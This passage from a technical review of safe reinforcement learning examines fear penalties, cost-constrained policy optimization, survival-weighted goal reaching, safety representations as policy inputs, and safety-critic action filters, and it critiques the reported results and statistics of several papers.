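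Lipton and colleagues designed a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the curse. The agent moves along a line and earns more as it gets closer to a fatal edge. The ordinary network kept failing, while every agent with intrinsic fear permanently stopped failing within 14 episodes. On Cart-Pole, the ordinary network typically dropped the pole 4,000 to 5,000 times. The better runs with intrinsic fear lasted for millions of steps with a few hundred failures.

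The penalty could also disrupt training. Early Cart-Pole episodes all ended within 20 steps, so with k set to 20, every state counted as dangerous and training diverged. The researchers therefore raised the fear factor gradually over the first million steps.

The result was different on Seaquest, an Atari game in which losing a life counted as a catastrophe. Agents trained with the intrinsic fear penalty scored much higher than the others but lost about as many lives. They seemed to lose fewer lives at first and more later on, in exchange for points. Lipton and colleagues also report improvements on Asteroids and Freeway.

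### What the penalty can cost

A penalty changes what the agent maximises, so it can change which policy is best. The 2016 paper proves that the best policy stays the same if it never enters a danger state and the fear model outputs zero everywhere else. The 2018 version relaxes the first condition. If an optimal policy spends at most a share ε of its steps in the danger zone, the penalty reduces the average reward per step by at most λε.

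The proof is short. Let J(π) be the return of a policy π without the penalty, and D(π) the average output of the fear model along the way. Let π* be the best policy without the penalty and π′ the best policy with it. Then

J(π′) ≥ J(π′) − λD(π′) ≥ J(π*) − λD(π*) ≥ J(π*) − λε

The first step holds because the penalty is never negative, and the second because π′ is the best policy with the penalty. The third holds because π* spends at most a fraction ε of its steps in the danger zone, and the fear model outputs at most 1 there and 0 elsewhere. If reward is totalled over an episode, the same argument limits the loss to λ times the expected number of steps π* spends in the danger zone.

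The limit is of little use when the best route runs beside the hazard. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel in 10 steps along the edge of a quay or in 30 steps by an inland route. Each step deducts one point, a delivery adds 50, and a well-trained robot never falls in, so the quay route scores 40 points and the inland route 20. All 10 steps of the quay route are in the danger zone, so if λ is 5, the theorem's limit on the loss is 50 points, which is more than the robot can score on either route.

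The fear model's training data determines whether the robot stops using the quay. Half of the data comes from a list of danger states and half from a list of safe ones. Suppose that quay states make up 20% of the danger list, because of early falls, and 5% of the safe list. The best prediction for the quay is then 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 0.8. The robot would lose 40 points in penalties over ten steps there, so it goes inland.

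If the robot had kept using the quay safely until those states made up half of the safe list, the prediction would have dropped to 0.29 and the penalty to 14 points. The quay would then have been the better route again. But a robot that stays inland doesn't collect the safe crossings that would correct the prediction. As it adds inland states to the safe list, the quay's share shrinks and the predicted danger rises towards 1.

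The other condition, that the fear model outputs zero away from danger, is also hard to meet with a trained network. The altered target subtracts λ once for a catastrophe, while a constant output of f subtracts λf at every step, for a discounted total of λf/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this total exceeds λ when f is above 0.01. The agent then does better by failing at once, unless the task reward makes up for the extra penalty.

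Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) saw a similar result in a small study, *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. Their agent has to reach a goal along a simulated sidewalk, and entering the street ends the episode but carries no penalty itself. They trained a network on 38 three-step approaches to the street and 38 harmless movements, then penalised the agent when its recent movements resembled the approaches. In a version that compared single images, this penalty was never quite zero. Episodes averaged 61 steps, compared with 115 without the penalty, because ending the episode also ended the penalty.

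With three-step sequences and a moderate threshold for applying the penalty, the average rose to 135 steps out of a possible 150. However, the agent almost never reached the goal in any version. Average task reward was at most 0.001, compared with 0.769 for a method with access to an optimal policy. The study covered one task, with five runs of 1,000 episodes, so it gives only weak evidence that this kind of penalty prolongs survival.

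One kind of penalty never changes which policy is best. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) explains in an appendix that adding γf(s′) − f(s) to the reward, for any function f, shifts the total reward by an amount that does not depend on the policy. If f is −λF, the agent loses reward when it enters the danger zone and regains it when it leaves. The delivery robot would keep to the quay. Because the best policy stays the same, this kind of penalty can at most speed up learning, and can't make caution the best policy if recklessness earns more reward.

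### A penalty or a limit?

The fear factor was 40 on Adventure Seeker and 0.5 on Seaquest. The right value depends on the scale of the rewards and on how much danger is acceptable, so someone has to find it for each task.

Achiam and colleagues use a prediction of failure without adding it to the reward. Their algorithm looks for the policy update that most improves the reward while keeping the expected cost under a limit and the new policy close to the old one. The agent has a cost of 1 whenever it is in an unsafe state. The algorithm relies on approximations, so an update can overshoot the limit. To leave a margin, they apply the limit to a larger cost:

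C⁺ = C + Δ

where Δ is the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, according to a model that they retrain after every update.

Because Δ is never negative, any policy that keeps C⁺ under the limit also keeps C under it, however bad the model is. A bad model can still make the agent too cautious. C⁺ can also be much larger than C. If the model is certain of a violation for ten steps beforehand, that violation counts eleven times in C⁺.

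In their experiments, this cost shaping corrected nearly all of the overshoot, although the algorithm came close to meeting the limit without it. They then tested the same C⁺ as a fixed penalty on the reward. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot earned reward for running in a circle wider than the area it was supposed to stay in. With a penalty weight of 1, it pursued the reward and incurred a very high cost. With a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. Constrained Policy Optimization avoids the need to choose a fixed weight by recalculating it at every update, so the cost ends up near the limit.

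### When failure is already unavoidable

An engineer could instead penalise only failure itself, but the penalty must then be large enough to account for the delay between a mistake and the failure it causes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma calculate how large it must be in a deterministic system.

Suppose that failure follows at most H steps after a fatal mistake, that rewards range from r_min to r_max, and that after failing, the agent gets −C at every step forever. At best, the agent earns r_max for H steps before the penalty begins, for a total of

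[ r_max · (1 − γᴴ) − C · γᴴ ] / (1 − γ)

An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min / (1 − γ). The mistake is always the worse choice if the first total is smaller than the second, which gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

This is correct if H counts from the mistaken action. In the paper, H counts from the state after that action, so the paper's exponent should be H + 1.

The table shows the smallest sufficient penalty when rewards are between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99. An agent's total discounted reward is then at most 100.

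| Steps from mistake to failure | C per step | As a single penalty at failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The penalty grows exponentially because discounting shrinks penalties that come later. Penalising closeness to failure avoids this problem, at least in theory. If the fear model output 1 in every state from which failure is unavoidable and 0 in all others, a fear factor just above 1 would be enough for any H, since every step from the mistake onwards would lose points. But the model would have to recognise the states that lead unavoidably to failure all the way back to the mistake.

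Thomas, Luo and Ma tested their penalty in a program that learns a model of the environment and trains the agent partly on ten-step continuations generated by that model. The program recalculates C from the rewards observed so far. On four simulated robots, its rewards were similar to or higher than those of methods without such a model, with a fraction of the failures. Larger values of C reduced failures further but slowed progress on the task. The proof of safety assumes that the program plans for the worst of the model's plausible predictions. The tested version averaged them instead, which worked better in practice.

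They also sketch an extension to random outcomes, but it has a problem. An action counts as unsafe if its chance of ever leading to failure is at least p, even with the best choices afterwards. Let q be the smallest chance that an unsafe action leads to failure within H steps. The penalty must then satisfy

C · (qγᴴ − p) > r_max · (1 − qγᴴ) − (1 − p) · r_min

The paper notes that q cannot exceed p, which is true if risks of every size occur. But then the left side is never positive, while the right side is positive for rewards between 0 and 1, so no penalty is large enough. This makes sense, because an action just below the threshold is almost as risky as one just above it.

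The formula does work if there is a clear gap between safe and unsafe actions. For example, suppose safe actions lead to failure less than 1% of the time and unsafe ones at least 50% of the time within ten steps. With the same rewards and discount as in the table, C must then exceed 1.24, about twelve times the value for a deterministic system.

### Adding survival to the score

In August 2026, Li and colleagues proposed a penalty whose weight follows from the agent's objective. Their method, Safe-CRL, estimates survival mass (Z), the chance that a randomly chosen future step comes before the failure.

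Their agents learn to reach goals and stay there. For each action, a network learns a score that estimates

log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

where p(g | s, a) describes how likely the agent is to be at goal g at a future step before any failure, and p(g) describes how common that goal is in the data. The probabilities p(g | s, a) add up to 1 over all goals even if the agent fails almost immediately, so the score leaves out how much of the future the agent survives. The true value of an action is Z · p(g | s, a). Since the score is a logarithm, the program restores the missing factor by adding log Z.

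For instance, suppose two actions have the same score but survival masses of 0.9 and 0.3. Adding log Z makes the second action's score lower than the first's by log 3, or about 1.1. The agent would prefer the second action only if that action made being at the goal more than three times as likely during the steps the agent survives.

Because Z is at most 1, log Z acts as a penalty. The penalty is tiny for safe actions (0.01 when Z is 0.99) but grows without limit as Z approaches zero (4.6 when Z is 0.01). Its weight is 1 because Z multiplies the goal probability once. Li and colleagues also tried weights of 0.2 and 5. Larger weights generally increased survival, but their effect on reaching goals varied between tasks.

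Safe-CRL also corrects a weighting error in Scaling-CRL, the method it extends. Scaling-CRL gives every recorded future equal weight, but with γ = 0.99, a future that ends in failure after ten steps should have only 9.6% of the weight of an endless one. Safe-CRL applies this smaller weight.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on twelve tasks, with five training runs each and a limit of 1,000 steps per episode. They made the walking tasks harder for both methods by reducing the floor's friction and weakening the humanoid's motors. A walking robot fails if it falls or, in the pitfall tasks, if it enters a hazard. In the first two tasks, the robot must avoid obstacles, and the goal moves as soon as the robot reaches it, so time at the goal is always short. Each cell gives the result for Scaling-CRL, then for Safe-CRL.

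| Task | Steps at goal | Steps survived | Episodes that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 1.9 → 2.0 | 555 → 632 | 82% → 83% |
| Car Goal | 2.2 → 2.4 | 465 → 550 | 74% → 80% |
| Ant Goal | 277 → 684 | 422 → 911 | 87% → 81% |
| Humanoid Goal | 22 → 266 | 146 → 386 | 61% → 79% |
| Ant H-Maze | 391 → 413 | 587 → 796 | 58% → 54% |
| Ant Cross Maze | 216 → 314 | 426 → 785 | 56% → 46% |
| Ant Big Maze | 122 → 371 | 300 → 768 | 62% → 52% |
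| Humanoid U-Maze | 0.6 → 200 | 130 → 374 | 6% → 32% |
| Ant Big Pitfall | 117 → 452 | 295 → 821 | 73% → 63% |
| Ant Hardest Pitfall | 109 → 348 | 491 → 847 | 42% → 51% |
| Humanoid Loop Pitfall | 14 → 493 | 121 → 638 | 54% → 68% |
| Humanoid Big Pitfall | 8 → 474 | 112 → 647 | 31% → 67% |

Survival and time at the goal improved in every task, most of all for the humanoid, which used to fall within about 150 steps. But in five of the six ant tasks, the robot reached its goal in fewer episodes than before. The ant had been fairly good at reaching goals but bad at staying upright afterwards, so being more cautious made it arrive less often but stay longer when it did.

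Scaling-CRL is a weak baseline for safety because it chooses actions without considering survival. The only other baseline, an older goal-reaching method, has no special treatment of failure either. Safe-CRL has therefore not been tested against a well-tuned fear factor or a cost limit.

Nearly all the improvement came from adding log Z. On Humanoid Goal, with smaller networks, the robot spent 14 steps at the goal with neither change, 28 with the corrected weights alone, 289 with log Z alone and 297 with both. The network that estimates Z is small and added about 3% to the training time.

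The benefit was larger when the agent still had something to do after reaching a goal. With moving goals, survival time improved by 14% on Point Goal and 18% on Car Goal, compared with 5% and 2% when the goal stayed in place.

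## Does it help to give the estimate to the policy as an input?

Instead of penalising an agent for being close to failure, a program can tell it how close it is and leave the rest to the policy. Mani and colleagues do this in Safety Representations for Policy Learning (SRPL), which Mani and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. The program runs the steps-to-cost model on the current state s and appends the output to the state:

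policy input = [ s, S(s) ]

With a horizon of 40 steps and bins of four steps each, S(s) is a list of ten probabilities. If the agent receives camera images, a network first compresses each image into a shorter list of features, and the program appends the ten probabilities to that list.

SRPL does not change the reward or the cost limit, and the policy has to learn from experience what the extra numbers mean. If states with a high chance of early failure also lead to large rewards, the policy can learn to pass through them. A penalty could send the delivery robot from the previous section inland even though it never fell off the quay, whereas with the estimate as an input, the quay would still be the better route.

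Because only the input changes, SRPL can be combined with most existing algorithms. The main difficulty is that each update to the steps-to-cost model also changes the policy's input. If an algorithm keeps the policy fixed while it collects a batch of episodes, the model can safely learn faster than the policy. For algorithms that update the policy at almost every step, Mani and colleagues found that frequent changes to the model destabilised training, so they updated the model much less often.

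### Why would a redundant input help?

The steps-to-cost model calculates S(s) from the state s, which the policy already receives. A policy with a large enough network could calculate S(s) itself, so the best possible policy is equally good with and without the extra input. SRPL can therefore help only by changing what an agent learns from a limited amount of experience.

Mani and colleagues base their explanation on primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning agents to be influenced too strongly by their earliest experiences. An untrained agent fails often and receives many penalties, so it learns to overestimate the risk of every state. It then explores less and collects little evidence that would correct the mistake. An estimate of the steps to failure lets the agent connect the penalties to the states that are close to failure.

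Another possible explanation doesn't depend on any bias. Several of the algorithms in the experiments are on-policy, meaning they learn only from the current policy's episodes and then discard them. The steps-to-cost model also learns from older episodes. Its output adds no information about the present state, but it reflects what happened after similar states in those older episodes, which the policy's own updates no longer include. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained only on the current policy's episodes also helped, though less.

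Two other experiments by Mani and colleagues were meant to show the bias, but neither is conclusive. In the first, they trained Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to turn a pen with a simulated robot hand, under increasingly strict cost limits. At a limit of 0.01, the hand stopped moving, which they interpret as overcaution learned from early penalties. But that limit allows only one dropped pen in a hundred episodes, which a policy still learning to turn the pen can hardly meet. Keeping the hand still may be the best way to obey the limit.

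The second experiment tried an established remedy for primacy bias, which is to reset the agent during training. Deep Q-networks with resets failed far more often than those without, and their performance did not improve significantly. Mani and colleagues conclude that resets are too dangerous where failures matter. But if early bias was what held the agents back, removing it should have improved their performance. (One possible reply is that an agent fails often again after each reset, so the bias could return.)

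### The island with the true distance

The main evidence for their explanation comes from the island described in the first section. Mani and colleagues made four versions with different starts, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode so that the agent couldn't memorise a route. Entering the water incurred a heavy penalty and ended the episode, and the agent got a reward only for reaching the goal. The agent saw an image of the whole grid. One deep Q-network also received the true number of cells to the nearest water.

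The network without the distance as an input learned to stay out of the water by moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start, and it did not reach the goal consistently. It gave every state a low value. The network with the distance gave low values to cells next to the water and high values to cells three steps away from it. It explored more of the island and learned an optimal policy.

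This shows that a redundant input can make a large difference. The image already contains every water cell, so the agent could have worked out the distance from it.

The experiment gives weaker support for the claim about early penalties. An agent has to learn to work out distances from an image, so one that is given the distance would probably learn faster even if it had no bias. The low values aren't conclusive either. Only reaching the goal gives a reward, so an agent that rarely reaches it has little reason to assign a high value to any state, however accurately it judges the risk. Repeating the experiment with a mild penalty would test the claim directly. If providing the distance then made little difference, the penalties would be the likely cause.

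The true distance is also available from the first episode, unlike a learned estimate. By the time a steps-to-cost model can distinguish risky states from safe ones, the agent has already received many of the early penalties that are supposed to cause the bias.

### Results with a learned estimate

Mani and colleagues then tested the learned estimate on four simulated tasks. In the first, the robot hand turns a pen without dropping it. In the second, a car drives through traffic in the simulator MetaDrive. The other two are navigation tasks from Safety Gym, in which a simple robot has to reach a goal (PointGoal1) or press the right buttons (PointButton1) while avoiding hazards.

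SRPL was added to CPO and three other on-policy algorithms, and each version was trained five times with different random seeds. Of the other three, TRPO-PID adjusts the weight of a cost penalty with a feedback controller, CRPO switches between raising the reward and lowering the cost, and SauteRL appends the remaining cost budget to the state. The table gives the average without SRPL, then with it.

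| Algorithm | Pens dropped in training | Driving success | PointGoal1 return | PointGoal1 cost per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 0.09 → 0.47 | 6.25 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 0.08 → 0.12 | 2.96 → 7.31 | 1.09 → 1.07 |
| SauteRL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 0.08 → 0.15 | 3.63 → 4.46 | 1.08 → 1.05 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 0.22 → 0.53 | 7.49 → 10.49 | 1.58 → 1.51 |

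Across the four tasks, performance and safety both improved in all 16 combinations of task and algorithm. This consistency is the best evidence for SRPL, since many of the individual differences are small compared with the variation between runs. If the ± values are standard deviations, the drop in CPO's pen failures is about four times its standard error, and the rise in CPO's driving success is about 2.4 times its standard error. CRPO's total driving cost fell only from 2,966 to 2,889, which is well within the variation between runs. Mani and colleagues also tuned the settings of the steps-to-cost model, while most of the original algorithms used published settings, so a little of the advantage may come from extra tuning.

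In Safety Gym, SRPL improved performance much more than safety. Adding it to CPO nearly doubled the return on PointGoal1 and reduced the cost by 7%. If episodes last 1,000 steps, which is standard in Safety Gym, the average cost per episode during training was about 16 without SRPL and 15 with it, both above the limit of 10.

An agent can reduce failures by attempting less, so Mani and colleagues also compared CPO with and without SRPL at several levels of strictness, using the robot hand and a four-legged walking robot. SRPL generally gave a better trade-off between return and failures, and its advantage grew as the safety requirement became stricter. On two other walking robots, it increased return, reduced failures or did both, depending on the algorithm. It also sped up learning on the Safety Gym tasks for two off-policy algorithms, which reuse old episodes.

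SauteRL also adds a safety signal to the state. Its signal, the remaining cost budget, does contain new information, since the agent can't tell from its current position how much cost it has already incurred. On its own, SauteRL kept costs low in Safety Gym but dropped the most pens and had by far the highest driving cost. Mani and colleagues suspect that the budget is of little use in those two tasks because it stays the same until the first violation. Since it only tracks past costs, it doesn't warn the agent of the next one.

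The form of the estimate seems to matter as well. CPO did not improve when Mani and colleagues added a single number to the policy's input, the expected likelihood of failure under the current policy. The reason may be that one number can't distinguish an urgent risk from a distant one, as in the earlier example of three agents with a critic value of 0.50. Mani and colleagues' explanation, that CPO's cost critic already captures this information, is less likely because CPO uses the critic to calculate updates and never gives its output to the policy.

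### Different sensors

Mani and colleagues repeated the PointGoal1 experiment with a depth camera and a colour camera in place of LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They conclude that SRPL becomes more important as observations become more complex. The table compares CPO with and without SRPL.

| Sensor | Return | Cost per 100 steps | Published change in cost | Change calculated from the raw costs |
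|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR | 6.45 → 11.63 | 1.61 → 1.49 | −19.67% | −7% |
| Depth camera | 3.78 → 9.44 | 1.91 → 1.66 | −27.47% | −13% |
| Colour camera | 2.54 → 8.13 | 2.0 → 1.7 | −30.01% | −15% |

The published percentages are about twice as large as the raw costs imply. They match if one first subtracts 1 from every cost. For LiDAR, the cost then falls from 0.61 to 0.49, which is a reduction of 19.67%. With episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 per 100 steps is exactly the limit of 10 per episode, so the published figures may describe the cost above the limit. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but the paper labels it as the change in the cost rate. (CPO's LiDAR return also differs slightly from the 6.25 in the main results.)

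The percentages for return are misleading in another way, because they make SRPL look more helpful with cameras. Mani and colleagues report gains of 78%, 150% and 220%, but the absolute gains are almost the same, at 5.2, 5.7 and 5.6 points. The percentages grow because CPO without SRPL does worse with cameras. The reduction in cost does grow, from 0.12 to 0.30, but for the colour camera it is smaller than the published ± value of either version.

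### Using the estimate in a new task

If the agent's early failures are the problem, a steps-to-cost model that works from the first episode would help. Mani and colleagues tested this by training a model on PointButton1 and moving it to PointGoal1. They merged the LiDAR readings for different kinds of object into one so that the states of both tasks had the same format.

With a new policy and an unchanged transferred model, CPO learned faster and met the cost limit sooner than without SRPL. Its final performance was lower than with a model trained from scratch on PointGoal1, probably because unsafe states are distributed differently in the two tasks. Continuing to train the transferred model removed this disadvantage, and the agent still met the limit sooner. When the policy was transferred too, the unchanged model sped up learning, and continuing to train the model improved both speed and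 safety.

The unchanged model also helped when PointGoal1 had a different cost limit from PointButton1. This makes sense because the number of steps to a hazard doesn't depend on how many violations the designer allows.

These experiments fill part of the gap left by the island, since the agent had a learned estimate from the start. They also fit the idea that SRPL works as a memory, because the transferred model contains experience from another task that a new policy could not have extracted from the state. However, the two tasks share a robot and some hazards, and the agent had to fail in the first task to provide that experience.

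### Recorded traffic

In December 2025, Keswani and Bhattacharyya tested SRPL on recordings of real traffic. They took 5,000 training scenarios and 1,000 test scenarios from each of the Waymo Open Motion and NuPlan datasets, and replayed them in MetaDrive with other vehicles that react to the agent. The Waymo scenarios have more vehicles, more intersections and longer routes than the NuPlan ones.

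The study used a horizon of 60 steps divided into bins of two steps, so the policy received 30 extra numbers. It tested five algorithms with four random seeds each. Three were versions of CPO, TRPO-PID and CRPO. The other two, PPO-Lagrangian and P3O, subtract a cost penalty from the objective in different ways. Success is the share of scenarios in which the car reaches its destination, and each collision or departure from the road adds 2 to the cost.

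| Algorithm | Waymo success | Waymo cost | NuPlan success | NuPlan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.88 → 0.82 | 2.00 → 1.52 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 3.26 → 1.33 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.81 → 0.90 | 2.03 → 1.54 | 0.72 → 0.66 | 1.57 → 1.15 |
| TRPO-PID | 0.67 → 0.92 | 1.15 → 1.22 | 0.52 → 0.71 | 2.49 → 5.17 |
| CRPO | 0.82 → 0.83 | 2.61 → 1.60 | 0.92 → 0.74 | 1.56 → 3.52 |
| P3O | 0.89 → 0.93 | 1.96 → 1.25 | 0.78 → 0.85 | 3.24 → 2.75 |

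P3O is the only algorithm that improved in all four columns. PPO-Lagrangian improved on both measures for Waymo, but on NuPlan its success rate fell along with its cost. Across the five algorithms, SRPL raised average success on Waymo from 0.81 to 0.88 and cut average cost by about a quarter. On NuPlan, average success stayed at 0.75 and average cost rose by about 15%.

Even the best agents were far from safe. The lowest cost in the table is 1.15 on both datasets, whereas replaying the original human driving gave a cost of 0.16 on Waymo and 0.07 on NuPlan.

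Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that SRPL made CPO too conservative in complex traffic. That may explain the lower success and cost, but the car also left the road in 21% of Waymo scenarios, up from 16%, which is surprising if the policy was too cautious. The TRPO-PID results are hard to reconcile with the explanation based on early penalties. Without SRPL, TRPO-PID left the road in 36% of Waymo scenarios and 48% of NuPlan scenarios, so it was hardly stuck being too cautious. SRPL reduced these figures to 12% and 20%, but TRPO-PID's NuPlan cost still doubled, presumably because of collisions or longer stretches off the road.

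The change in CPO is especially puzzling because SRPL raised its success rate from 9% to 47% in the earlier MetaDrive experiment. However, CPO without SRPL already succeeded in 88% of Waymo scenarios in the new study. The other algorithms in the new study show a similar pattern. TRPO-PID had the lowest success rate without SRPL on both datasets and gained the most, while CRPO on NuPlan had the highest and lost the most. Perhaps SRPL mainly helps agents that would otherwise learn badly, but chance would produce this pattern too. With only four training runs, an algorithm that scored poorly may have been unlucky, and would then probably score better in a second set of runs with or without SRPL.

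### What the significance tests measure

Keswani and Bhattacharyya ran each pair of agents, with and without SRPL, on the same 1,000 test scenarios and applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. Pairing the scenarios is sensible because it keeps variation in their difficulty from obscuring the comparison. The test can then show whether two sets of trained agents perform differently on scenarios of this kind.

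The test can't show whether SRPL caused the difference, because training the same algorithm twice with different seeds also produces different agents. In the earlier MetaDrive experiment, success for CPO with SRPL was 0.47 ± 0.34 over five runs. If two ordinary CPO agents that differed only in their seed succeeded in 82% and 88% of the same 1,000 scenarios, the test would very probably give a significant result. To measure the effect of SRPL, each training run would have to count as a single observation. With four runs using SRPL and four without it, a standard rank test could then reach p < 0.05 only if every run with SRPL beat every run without it, or the reverse.

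The researchers also made no correction for multiple comparisons. Including the transfer tests below, they ran 40 tests, comparing success and cost for five algorithms in four settings. If SRPL had no effect and the tests were otherwise sound, about two would be significant by chance. But 29 were significant, so the missing correction matters much less than the variation between training runs. Of those 29 differences, 19 favoured SRPL and 10 went against it. Either an unreliable effect or luck in training would produce such a mixture.

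Some of the published significance results are surprising given the averages, even though a rank test can disagree with a difference in averages. For example, the paper marks P3O's cost reduction on NuPlan (3.24 to 2.75) as significant but not CPO's much larger one (3.26 to 1.33).

The effect sizes are also too large. Keswani and Bhattacharyya define the effect size as r = |z|/√n, where z is the test statistic and n the sample size, and report r = 0.85 for PPO-Lagrangian's success on Waymo. Success is a yes-or-no outcome, so only scenarios where the outcome changed affect the test. A rise from 0.81 to 0.90 means a net gain of about 90 scenarios. In the most favourable case, 90 failures became successes and no success became a failure, which gives

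z = 90/√90 ≈ 9.5  and  r = 9.5/√1000 ≈ 0.30

A value of 0.85 is possible if n counts only the scenarios whose outcome changed. It would then mean that most of the changes were improvements, not that the effect over all 1,000 scenarios was large.

### New roads and noisy sensors

Keswani and Bhattacharyya also tested each agent on the dataset it had not been trained on, and the results were again mixed. For agents trained on Waymo and tested on NuPlan, SRPL raised CPO's success from 0.79 to 0.83 and cut its cost from 2.13 to 0.86, but lowered P3O's success from 0.75 to 0.56. For agents trained on NuPlan and tested on Waymo, SRPL raised P3O's success from 0.74 to 0.92 but lowered CRPO's from 0.90 to 0.71. Over both directions, SRPL improved 11 of 20 comparisons of success and cost, which is weak support for the paper's claim that it improves generalisation.

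The researchers recommend PPO-Lagrangian with SRPL when low cost is the priority, though fewer collisions are not much use if the car seldom arrives. SRPL reduced PPO-Lagrangian's cost in all four settings, but its success fell in three of them, from 0.65 to 0.49 in the worst case.

Keswani and Bhattacharyya added random noise to the LiDAR readings of agents trained on Waymo and ran them on 500 scenarios at each noise level. CPO's cost rose from about 2 to more than 10 even at fairly low noise levels, but with SRPL it stayed below 3 at every level tested. Under low to moderate noise, other algorithms also kept higher rewards and lower costs with SRPL than without it.

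To find out why, they compared CPO's actions with and without noise for 100 observations. SRPL reduced the variation in actions by 3.5 percentage points when the noise was 1% of the sensor range and by 79.7 points when it was 10%. Steadier actions are a plausible explanation, but the steps-to-cost model reads the same noisy sensors as the policy, so its output isn't free of noise either. That output may change little under noise, and the policy may rely on it instead of the raw readings. The low cost is the more important finding, because a car that ignored its sensors would also act steadily. The noise was simple and random, whereas rain or a dirty sensor would distort readings more systematically.

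Running the extra model also takes time. One prediction took 52 milliseconds on average, which Keswani and Bhattacharyya call minimal. For a car that chooses an action ten times a second, that would be about half the time available for each decision.

### Has anyone else confirmed the results?

The driving study is the closest thing to an independent replication of SRPL, and it only partly reproduced the benefits. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) shares three researchers with SRPL and used the same two Safety Gym tasks, the same four on-policy algorithms and also five seeds. It mentions SRPL as earlier work but does not compare the two methods, so it is not a second test of SRPL.

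SHAPO changes how the policy learns and leaves its input unchanged. Before each update, the program looks for a slightly altered policy that performs worse and calculates the update from that policy. In a simplified case, this gives more weight to rare actions that turn out badly and less to rare actions that turn out well. With the settings in the paper's example, a bad action three standard deviations from the policy's average would count for about 30% more than usual, and an equally rare good one for about 24% less. SHAPO improved safety, performance or both for every algorithm tested, and reduced the number of episodes with very high safety penalties.

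SHAPO's pessimism may be compatible with the reasoning behind SRPL, although the two seem to conflict. If agents learn badly because early failures make them too cautious, giving failures even more weight should make the problem worse. But according to the SHAPO paper's analysis, the pessimism is low at the start of training, when the agent is meant to explore, and increases as the agent collects more data.

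## Can the estimate be used to correct or block actions?

A penalty or an extra input changes what an agent learns, but the policy can still choose a dangerous action. A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces or adjusts it if the predicted risk is too high. The filter has to compare the actions available in a state, so most of the networks in this section take both the state and a proposed action as input.

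### Rejecting risky actions

The simplest filter compares the predicted failure probability with a threshold. Srinivasan and colleagues used their safety critic this way in 2020. The program draws several actions from the policy, discards those whose predicted failure probability is above the threshold, and picks one of the rest, favouring those with higher probability under the policy. If none is left, it takes the action with the lowest predicted failure probability.

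The agent first practises on an easier task, where failures are tolerable, and the critic then filters its actions on a harder one. For example, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second before learning to run at 0.4. With the filter, it fell about 5% of the time while learning to run, roughly a third as often as without the filter. When a robot hand learned to rotate a cube, the filtered agent dropped the cube least often, but an unfiltered agent did the task better.

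The threshold controls how cautious the agent is. In a navigation task, a short route crossed a narrow bridge between two lava pits and a longer route went around them. With a threshold of 0.05 the agent took the longer route, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the discounted chance of failure below the threshold, but the proof holds only if the critic is exactly right and the practice task covered everything the agent later meets. It also needs every safe state to have an action that passes the filter, whereas the paper assumes only that each has an action with a non-zero chance of avoiding immediate failure. An action with a 1% chance of survival would satisfy that assumption, but it would not pass a filter that limits the chance of failure to 0.05.

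A real critic makes mistakes, especially about actions the agent has seldom tried. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. An extra term in the loss raises the predicted risk of actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already on record, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous than familiar ones. The threshold also changes during training:

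ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

Here χ is the highest acceptable failure rate and V is the share of recent episodes that failed. If γ is 0.99, χ is 0.1 and V is 0.04, the threshold is only 0.0006. If more than a tenth of recent episodes failed, the threshold is negative, so no genuine probability can pass. The program then takes the least risky of 100 sampled actions. (One sentence in the paper suggests that it always draws 100 actions and takes the least risky, in which case the threshold would make no difference.)

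Bharadhwaj and colleagues' method reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods on simulated robot tasks. They acknowledge that a few failures remain unavoidable.

### Choosing a threshold

Even a perfectly calibrated critic forces a choice between missed failures and needless interventions. Suppose that such a critic has rated 1,120 proposed actions:

| Predicted risk | Actions | Actions that would cause a fall | Harmless actions |
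|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 990 |

A threshold of 0.2 blocks 20 actions, 10 of them harmless. If the replacements are safe, this prevents 10 of the 30 falls. A threshold of 0.05 prevents 20 falls but blocks 100 harmless actions. To prevent all 30 falls, the filter would have to block every action.

The right threshold depends on how bad a fall is compared with a needless intervention. If a fall does F units of harm and a needless intervention does N, blocking an action with failure probability p is worthwhile when pF > (1 − p)N, or p > N/(N + F). A threshold of 0.05 is therefore right if a fall is 19 times as bad as a needless intervention. This calculation requires accurate probabilities, but a critic trained on batches with extra failures overestimates the risk, so it would block far more actions at the same threshold.

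### Slowing the approach to danger

With a fixed threshold, an agent can go from very safe to barely acceptable in a single step. Ju and colleagues' filter also limits how fast predicted safety, the output of their receding-horizon critic, can fall.

The critic consists of five networks, and the program averages the two most pessimistic predictions. If the networks predict 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, the result is 0.60, while the average of all five is 0.79. The standard deviation of the five predictions, 0.17 here, measures how much they disagree.

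If h is the predicted safety now, the next value has to satisfy

h_next ≥ h − 0.5 · (h − 0.5)

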